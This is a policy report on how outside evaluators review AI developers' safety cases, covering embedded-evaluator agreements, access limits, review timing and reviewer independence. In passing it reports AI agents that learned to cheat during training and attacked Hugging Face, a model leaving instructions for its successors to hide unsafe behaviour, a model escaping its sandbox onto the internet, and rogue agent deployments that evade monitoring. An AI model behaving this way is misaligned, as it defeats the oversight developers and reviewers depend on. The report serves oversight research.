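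In another experiment, Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A test of the late version would therefore have found the bad behaviour more easily. Neither experiment demonstrates the pattern Apollo fears most, in which a model remains dangerous after the signs disappear.

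Apollo Research's main example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Apollo wrote that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the break-in happened during safety testing, before release, so a reviewer waiting for the finished model would have started after the damage. The Model X safety case could have the same gap, because it covers use by employees but might leave out the agents the company runs in its own tests.

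To find the cause, OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. It found that complex cheating had become more common in a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI improved its search using what it had learned from the investigation, so it is uncertain whether an outsider with the same records would have noticed the pattern in time. A safety case written before July could not have mentioned the pattern because OpenAI had not yet found it.

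The incident is a better argument for early review than for Apollo's prediction about hidden scheming, the idea that dangerous behaviour disappears by the end of training. Training had reinforced the cheating, and the agents were still trying to cheat when they attacked Hugging Face. A test of the final version might therefore have revealed the same tendency, but too late.

Outside reviewers have not settled the question either. Reviewers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not check the company's explanation. METR's later proposal for reviewing developers, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes the question of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

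Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. It expects the burden to be manageable because reviewers could work during training without delaying a release. Some developers already do similar checks internally. Anthropic examined the training environments for Claude Mythos Preview, but admitted that it had not measured how well the process worked and had found some problems only after training on the affected environments. An outside reviewer could at least check how many problems Anthropic missed.

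### Whether staff interviews count as evidence

A developer might object that interviews produce impressions instead of evidence and that the company will choose who is interviewed. These objections have some merit. When METR published its first review, it had completed only one interview, after Anthropic asked for volunteers. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

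Who picks the witnesses greatly affects whether a reviewer hears about a fault. Suppose one employee in ten knows about a fault in Model X and would mention it if asked. A reviewer who picks ten people at random has a 65% chance of speaking to at least one of them, or 88% with twenty people. If the company picks the witnesses, the chance could be close to zero. A reviewer should choose names from the full staff list and the weekend rota, and speak to people separately.

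But the company also selects what goes into its safety case. In an interview, the reviewer can at least ask questions the writers did not expect. Anthropic corrected its account of how training had affected Claude's reasoning only after METR asked for details. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also acknowledges that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems.

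Impressions are most useful for deciding where to look. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents combines interviews, transcripts and a study of the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is stricter about interviews, and lets Apollo publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Asking for independent proof before publishing a serious accusation is reasonable, but a regulator should be free to investigate with much less evidence.

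Sometimes there will be no record. A manager may have told the Model X team in a corridor that the launch date would not move, or a tester may have stopped early because money ran out. If three people describe the same conversation without having conferred, that is reasonably good evidence that it took place. Other statements are easier to check because there should be a record. If an engineer says that staff usually leave Sunday's alarms until Monday, the reviewer can ask for the Sunday log entries and, if they are missing, ask whether someone deleted them and who.

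## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies in 2026

Outside reviewers can ask for particular log entries only if the company has agreed to show its logs. In 2026, several AI companies agreed to much more outside scrutiny than before. METR studied the AI agents that four developers run internally, and in November OpenAI signed agreements to let people from four organisations examine its models from inside the company. These arrangements are the fullest trial so far of giving outsiders access to AI developers' staff and systems, but no regulator takes part and the companies can refuse a second round.

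### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot, which began in February 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could survive the company's security and monitoring. The answers apply to the month from 16 February to 16 March. The pilot had five steps:

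1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.
2. Each company shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report.

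METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It used what the companies supplied, its own tests, published documents and the results from one of its researchers, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately.

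METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months.

A safety case review starts from one model and one document, whereas METR's pilot assessed whole companies. If a research team at the developer of Model X runs agents on computers that the monitor does not cover, the safety case for Model X might not mention those agents, but they would be within the scope of METR's assessment. However, the pilot was not tied to any decision. A company could release a model or give its agents more freedom the day before METR published its report, and the report would not affect whether the company was allowed to do so.

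METR's summary lists models and information among what each company provided, but not interviews. METR thanks company staff for the large amount of work they put into the exercise, but that work is different from letting an evaluator question the people who respond to alarms.

### What the companies could keep out of the report

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies received a draft for information only a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

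Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public detail about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The public report therefore omits, without a note, some interesting details that supported METR's main claims. Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any time before they approved information for the report. A company could therefore have read METR's private report on it, disliked it and withdrawn. Readers of the public report cannot know whether a fifth company did this.

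METR acknowledges that needing the companies' goodwill affected what it published. It objected only to the more serious redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because a regulator with limited staff would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

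METR did not keep its right to publish without approval. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post. The pilot did make this evaluation easier, because OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. But METR's freedom to publish changed between agreements with the same company. A law could keep that freedom constant, which a series of contracts does not do. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026.

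### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. These are external reviewers who work inside a developer for a period with some of an employee's access. Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Mowshowitz. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) dates Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" to 12 September. Apollo Research welcomed the commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published later that month, but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

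The pledges came soon after outsiders had investigated the Hugging Face incident, which showed how little reviewers can do in a short visit. OpenAI at first invited the three reviewers from METR and Redwood for only two days, though they ended up spending six there. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reviewers had at most 18 person-days to investigate an incident that involved about 1,200 agents. More access would not have helped them much without more time to read what they already had.

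"Employee-like" is also vague, since an engineer and an accountant at the same company can open very different files. In October, METR offered a more useful standard, which is that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. The company could check this by comparing an evaluator's permissions with those of an employee who works on the same problem, such as whether models deceive their developer. The employee could presumably also ask colleagues in person about something odd in the logs.

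### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI said the evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed.

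OpenAI was not legally required to sign the agreements, but it was under pressure. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

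| | What it will assess | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models and intermediate versions, code, training data, records of training and monitoring | Two reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, how well the company's monitors work | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
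| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while OpenAI trains them | Model internals during training | Some of what it learns; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

### Apollo's terms

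*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo Research staff would work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, they will contribute 24 person-months, about six times the effort that went into the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News reports that OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during its training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

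Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets, query intermediate versions of a model, and read reinforcement learning records that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. This is much of what Apollo had said it needed to detect signs of scheming that disappear before training ends. However, the access covers only the claims, models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

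OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because a training record can be embarrassing and also contain trade secrets. Apollo's main protection is what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

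The rules on contact with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may question and handles any follow-up on confidential information, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If any other employee approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Anthropic allowed freer contact in 2025, when METR could contact its employees privately for the first sabotage review.

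OpenAI has some reason for caution, since an employee might tell Apollo about an unrelated product or another company's secrets. But the rule is a serious obstacle for the employees an evaluator would most want to meet. For example, a member of the Model X team who knew that somebody had switched off the monitor for a weekend could not tell an evaluator in confidence unless the company had already put that team member on the list.

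Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof before it publishes what an employee said. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. In the Model X example, Apollo would check the monitor's records for the missing weekend. If those records were gone and OpenAI would not confirm the story, the public might learn only that Apollo could not reach a conclusion about monitoring.

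### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR has the most freedom to choose its methods. For its first assessment, it can set priorities, search the records as it likes and design experiments to draw out bad behaviour, but only for one reinforcement learning run. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that this assessment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The other assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitors recognise dangerous behaviour. The two sides had agreed to it only in outline when OpenAI announced the programme.

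Transluce published the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under those terms, Transluce staff will have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. OpenAI also approves the Transluce employees who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

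Transluce can ask to see other material, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can appeal a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

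Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is probably its most damaging restriction. If it found that an unreleased model routinely deceived employees, the committee would learn of this but the public would not. For Model X, the restriction would apply for as long as only the developer's staff used the model, when outsiders already know least about the risk. The committee could act on the finding, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company that built the model.

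Goodfire's role is closer to an adviser's. Its researchers will use their own software to watch training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, although he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings could make OpenAI's models safer, but they would not be an independent judgement on whether the models are safe enough.

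### Four assessments and no review of the whole safety case

OpenAI says that the assessments complement its safety cases, and several of them would be relevant to the four claims about Model X. Apollo would investigate whether the model secretly worked against its developer during internal use. METR could test the monitor. Transluce could judge whether the developer's tests were good enough to support what it said about the model's behaviour. Transluce's terms expressly include safety case documents.

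None of the published scopes covers how quickly staff respond to alarms, so the claim that they act within an hour would go unchecked. None of the four organisations is responsible for judging whether the claims together justify using the model, so at present OpenAI would have to combine their findings. Each organisation could report that its own part looked sound even if the overall argument had a gap between the parts.

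The agreements also only partly amount to collaborative review. The evaluators can examine evidence from training well before a product launch, earlier than most outside testing, but reading a model's training records is different from commenting on a draft of the safety case. Transluce comes closest to influencing OpenAI's decisions. It hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access and plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

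### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce describes its access as not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters because employees often discuss a problem in chat long before anyone mentions it in a formal document. For example, the reviewers of Model X might learn from staff messages that nobody answers an alarm on Sundays.

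Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety employee, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz is more positive about the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work, but he agrees that it does not meet the promise. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's 12 September statement. He hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to the original promise.

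Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that the assessments are not really independent because OpenAI approves members of some of the teams, chooses which staff they can speak to and gives each organisation different terms. A company has good reason to run security checks on outsiders who will see its most sensitive systems, and different assessments do need different access. But choosing which staff the evaluators can speak to is much harder to defend, because it lets the company influence what they find out.

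Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally.

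OpenAI's point about standards is only partly right. No regulator has set any, but METR had published its proposal a month earlier, and OpenAI measured its own programme against it in the footnote. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI could have adopted either as a starting point. Its other answer is better, because if evaluators ask for more people and OpenAI usually agrees, the list will matter much less than the critics fear. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, which should provide some evidence of how often that happens.

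### The dispute over Apollo's scope

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

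Both descriptions could be true, because the most important run in the company could still be one part of one model's training. Chen confirmed that the run is a reinforcement learning run and that it used more computing power than any other OpenAI has carried out.

One of the claims Apollo agreed to assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control. Records from a single training run can disprove this if they contain a clear counterexample, but they cannot establish it for the rest of the model's training or for other models. Apollo also needs logs of real work to check for subversion during internal use, and a training run does not contain them. Nightingale's researchers called Apollo's access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

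Meinke's complaint is easier to understand after reading OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI limited METR's first assessment to the largest reinforcement learning run, but promised Apollo "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for its first stage, which suggests more than one model. If OpenAI later gave Apollo only the run it had described for METR, the scope did become narrower, regardless of what Chen thinks of Meinke's wording. However, the word "selected" gives OpenAI wide discretion over what to share, and Chen was describing only the initial access.

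Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell which requests it would refuse. OpenAI also has not said which part of Meinke's statement is inaccurate. A dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers, like the one Transluce has promised, would settle much of the argument.

The dispute does show that an embedded evaluator can complain in public while its assessment is still going on. This is valuable because people outside OpenAI might otherwise have assumed for months that Apollo had the access Altman promised. Complaining is also risky, because Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation for the rest of the pilot, and a senior executive there has now publicly accused Apollo's head of research of misrepresentation. METR chose a quieter approach with the four companies in its pilot and accepted that some unflattering material would stay out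 of the report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He therefore knew what outside investigators need when he criticized the November agreements, but the company had also recently fired him.

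The timing does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, or that it dismissed Korbak for helping outsiders. Losing him could still make the next investigation harder, because an evaluator who arrives for six weeks depends on someone inside who knows which team holds a record, what an abbreviation in a log means and whom to ask when a file is missing. A replacement would need time to learn this.

It is too early to know whether the dismissals have made other employees less willing to talk. Merely thinking it possible that the company punished someone for cooperating could make staff more careful. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on the approved list also has to accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation before it properly begins. Apollo can offer such an employee only what its agreement with OpenAI allows, while a regulator with legal powers could promise confidentiality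 and protection from dismissal, as California's SB 53 already does for some staff.

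## When review must start and how long it takes

OpenAI has given Transluce six weeks of access and Apollo four months, but it has not said that any decision about a model will wait for their findings. Findings can change a decision only if they arrive before it is made, so the right time to start a review depends on which decision it is meant to inform and how long the reviewers need.

### What a safety case can contain at each decision

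Buhl and colleagues propose safety cases for both developing and deploying a system, and they count training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Developers also have to decide whether to change a model that people already use.

| Decision | What the safety case can contain | What is still unknown |
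|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The planned data and rewards, tests of the sandbox and monitors, results from smaller runs | How the trained model will behave |
| Continue the run | Tests of intermediate versions, records of what the model has done so far | What further training will change |
| Allow internal deployment | Tests of the trained model with the tools employees will give it, alarm drills | How the model behaves over months of real work |
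| Release to the public | Logs from internal use, tests of the safeguards for customers | What outside users will try |
| Change a model in use | Incident records, and an argument about what the change affects | Which earlier results still apply |

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes during training, when it knows least about the model's behaviour. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A safety case for training that relies on isolation therefore provides little evidence about whether internal deployment is safe.

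Internal deployment can also make later models more dangerous. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how a model used internally might weaken a company's safeguards, deliberately or because employees rely on it too much. A later model could then exploit the weakness. If review started just before the first model's public release, the safeguards might already be weakened.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. A review tied to the release date would be too late for a model with "Critical" capability.

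### METR's reviews came after the releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and METR published its pilot review on 28 October, 159 days later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March, 35 days later. On 8 May, 92 days after the release of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research.

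METR had not privately reviewed the two sabotage reports before Anthropic released the models either. Anthropic sent METR the first draft of the pilot report 90 days after releasing Opus 4, and the Opus 4.6 report six days after releasing that model. METR might have raised concerns in other ways, but Anthropic could not have considered METR's view of the reports' arguments when it decided to release the models.

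The reviews could still inform later decisions. In the pilot, METR thought its conclusion would also hold for other models within the scope Anthropic had set. A late review can therefore also serve as an early review of the next model, as long as that model is within the scope.

METR could probably have finished its review of Opus 4.6 before launch if Anthropic had completed its report a month ahead. METR returned a draft 14 days after receiving the report and published its review 15 days later. But METR was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents, so a review before launch would have needed other evidence, such as records of several weeks of internal use.

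A month may also be too short to settle every disagreement. When Anthropic published the pilot report, it thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of its differences with the reviewers, but it published anyway because it considered the subject urgent. A regulator would need a rule for unresolved disagreements, such as refusing permission until the developer had answered the serious objections and letting the minor ones wait for the next review.

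### How many reviewers a regulator would need

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Six people working on it full time would have needed about three weeks:

4 person-months ÷ 6 reviewers ≈ 0.67 months

Suppose that developers release twelve frontier models a year and each safety case needs two rounds of review. The work would occupy eight full-time reviewers:

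12 releases × 2 rounds × 4 person-months = 96 person-months a year

96 ÷ 12 months = 8 reviewers

These figures depend on several assumptions, and the errors run in both directions:

- **The work divides perfectly.** It doesn't. The DeepMind reviewers first read the case separately, then modelled the system and worked out how it might cause harm. They needed much of this before they could finish their counter-cases, so three weeks is optimistic.
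- **A second round takes as long as the first.** It should usually be shorter, because the reviewers already know the system.
- **Another review would take as long as this one.** Some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, and the team had to write material that DeepMind had not supplied. Experienced reviewers with a complete submission could be faster.
- **Each release needs one safety case.** DeepMind's covered only harm from misalignment. The company also assesses misuse and the automation of AI research. Three cases of similar size for each release would require 24 reviewers.
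- **Reviewers do nothing else.** Holidays, training and meetings would all increase the number.

The average also doesn't account for queues. If eight people worked on one safety case at a time, each round would take half a month and two rounds would take a whole month, leaving no time to wait for the developer's answers between rounds. A second model submitted in the same week would have to wait. A regulator would need spare staff or at least two teams.

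There may be more than twelve releases a year. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after its predecessor came out, and Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) that the release cycle had become too fast. If five companies each released a model every two months, the 30 releases a year would be enough work for 20 reviewers, still fewer than the 45 to 120 people bank-style supervision might require. The harder problem would be completing each review in the few weeks between a model's completion and its planned launch.

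Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues left open whether reviewers could work faster, how many rounds they would need and whether they should join earlier in development. METR's two-week draft is an encouraging sign that reviewers could work faster, although METR already knew Anthropic's methods from the pilot and could ask the company questions.

### Review periods in other industries

The European Medicines Agency's standard 210-day limit for reviewing a drug would be impractical for most AI models. A review of Opus 4.6 that began on its release date would have ended on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5 by the end of that month. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a drug with a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for priority drugs. Drug regulators can take this long because the substance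 doesn't change during the review and patients may use it for decades.

The European agency's practice of stopping the clock while it waits for answers would transfer better to AI regulation, because a company can't use up the review period by answering slowly. If an AI regulator with a 30-day limit did the same, a developer that needed two weeks to find its alarm log would delay its own launch, and the regulator would still have its full 30 days.

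Reviews of nuclear designs take much longer. Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, from January 2017 to February 2022. Those five years are about a twelfth of the reactor's planned 60-year life. For an AI model sold for one year, the same share would be one month. This explains why AI developers would resist a delay that a reactor company can accept. It doesn't show that a month is enough for a sound judgement, since a short commercial life doesn't make a dangerous model any simpler.

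Britain's rules for offshore installations are the most useful precedent. The operator of a new production installation must submit its safety case at least six months before operations begin, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. The deadline depends on when the dangerous activity starts rather than when a product is sold. For AI, the equivalent date could be the first day of internal deployment. Six months is too long for most models, but a developer could submit its monitoring plan and alarm procedures that early, then send test results a month before employees first use the model.

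### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents for frontier reinforcement learning would move the first decision point to training, covering both starting and continuing a run. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, eight days after a model in training used a gap in the company's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

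The safety case would cover three kinds of protection:

1. **Alignment training.** The developer checks its training data and corrects tasks that reward cheating. If the model recognises tests too often, specific limits would block the run, according to The Indian Express.
2. **Containment.** The developer repeatedly attacks its own sandboxes and the computers around them to find gaps. It stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
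3. **Monitoring.** The developer watches for misbehaviour during the run. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically.

According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team would then look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team would have to answer the report before senior managers decided whether to use their vetoes. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case, and the developer would have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermined the case.

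An outside reviewer could fit well into this sequence, since the dissent report already requires the developer to finish a text and answer criticism of it. A regulator could read the text, the dissent report and the reply before the run began, but the developer would have to submit them several weeks ahead to avoid leaving expensive computers idle during the review. For a run already under way, the regulator and developer could agree in advance on points at which training must stop unless the regulator has approved the next part. The developer could submit its latest results before each point and keep training until then while the regulator read them.

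Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now, but he doubts that this would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also distrusts arguments that depend on listing every risk. A developer could follow the guidelines carefully and still need a separate safety case before its employees used the model.

### Judging a model before it exists

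A reviewer who approves a training run cannot test the model it will produce. OpenAI expects new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, so results from smaller models may be poor predictors. Even a close successor can behave worse. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more willing to go beyond its task without asking. A reviewer who had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results would have been too optimistic about its successor.

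This is a strong objection to approving a model's release before the model is trained, but a much weaker one to reviewing the training run, because the sandbox, the monitors and the people who answer alarms already exist. The September incident began with a fault in network settings. A reviewer might have missed it, but could have found it without knowing how the finished model would behave.

Developers can also gather evidence in steps. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. An outside reviewer could have read those results before the large run. The results might not apply fully at the larger scale, so the reviewer could approve only the first part of the run and require new tests before the rest.

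OpenAI's later *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) would tie some of these decisions to measured capability. It argues that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before they go beyond successive capability thresholds. It suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and focusing at first on whether monitors can reliably detect unsafe behaviour. A reviewer could then test an intermediate version near the threshold instead of guessing about the final one. This works only if perplexity tracks dangerous abilities closely enough, and a model might become better at hacking without crossing a threshold.

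Early review also requires more staff. If a regulator held two full rounds at each of four decisions for twelve models a year, it would need 32 reviewers by the earlier calculation, instead of eight. The real number should be lower because much of the material would carry over from one decision to the next. A regulator short of staff should probably still give priority to the internal deployment decision, when there is a trained model to test but the public does not yet have it.

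### What should reopen a review

A developer can change a model, its tools or its safeguards the day after a reviewer approves them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. For Model X, the developer could agree in advance which changes would reopen which claims:

- After further training, the reviewer should recheck whether the model can do the dangerous task and whether it behaves the same outside tests. The GPT-6.1 Astra results show why a new version should not inherit the old answers.
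- If employees connect the model to a new tool, the reviewer should repeat the capability tests with that tool and check that the monitor records its use.
- If a research team moves its agents to different computers, the reviewer should check the monitor's coverage again.
- If the developer cuts the weekend rota, it should repeat the alarm drill.
- If the model tries to get around a safeguard, the reviewer should reconsider the claim about its behaviour, even if the safeguard worked. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's guidelines and wants developers to treat a blocked attempt as an incident.

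Reviewers shouldn't have to reread the whole safety case after each change. A cut in the staff rota, for example, doesn't affect whether the model can perform the dangerous task. But a new tool could affect several claims at once, and the developer has an incentive to call the effect small. The regulator should therefore see a list of all changes, including those the developer considers unimportant, and choose some to check.

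According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI already accepts two such triggers for its EU Model Reports: further training that changes a model's capabilities, and new integrations that increase the risk. British offshore law is stricter about timing and normally requires operators to submit a material change to the safety case three months before making it. Three months would be too long for most AI updates, but it is right that the regulator accepts the new argument before the operator acts on it.

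Employees may gradually give Model X more work and check less of it without anyone deciding to change the rules, so the change has no obvious date. METR wants outside organisations to assess the risks of internal use periodically throughout the industry, and regular assessments could catch such changes. The reviewer could compare this quarter's Model X logs with those behind the original approval, and look for jobs that employees used to check but no longer do.

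## How reviewers lose independence from the developer

A reviewer who returns to Model X every quarter gets to know the developer's staff and why they work as they do. This familiarity helps the reviewer notice a change in the logs, but it also makes it harder to criticise the people responsible. Official inquiries into an Alzheimer's drug, the Boeing 737 MAX and a British military aircraft all criticised people whose job was to check a company's work independently. Closeness to the company explains some of these failures much better than others.

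### Four kinds of independence

Independence from the developer has four parts:

- financial: the developer cannot raise, cut or withhold the reviewer's income;
- organisational: the reviewer does not work for the developer, which has no say in who carries out the review;
- of judgement: the reviewer has no stake in the answer and does not simply take over the developer's view of the risk;
- editorial: the reviewer decides what to publish and when.

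A reviewer can have one kind of independence without another. METR took no payment for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but needed OpenAI's approval to publish, so it was financially but not editorially independent. Transluce is also unpaid, but it lacks some organisational independence because OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part.

Whether a funder can withdraw its money matters more to a reviewer's independence than who the funder is. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but the law obliges them to pay, so an operator cannot withhold payment when an inspector finds a fault.

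Independence of judgement is the hardest kind to see from outside. Suppose a public body with its own budget and website reviews Model X, and two of its experts spent the previous five years designing the developer's monitor. They would be free to publish criticism of the monitor, but they might not notice flaws in their own design.

### Helping with the text and adopting its framing

In April, the reviewer of Model X suggests weekend drills to test how fast staff answer alarms. The developer runs four, staff respond within an hour each time, and the safety case cites the results. In June, the reviewer realises that staff could have guessed when the drills would happen. To report this, the reviewer has to admit suggesting a badly designed test, which the developer ran in good faith.

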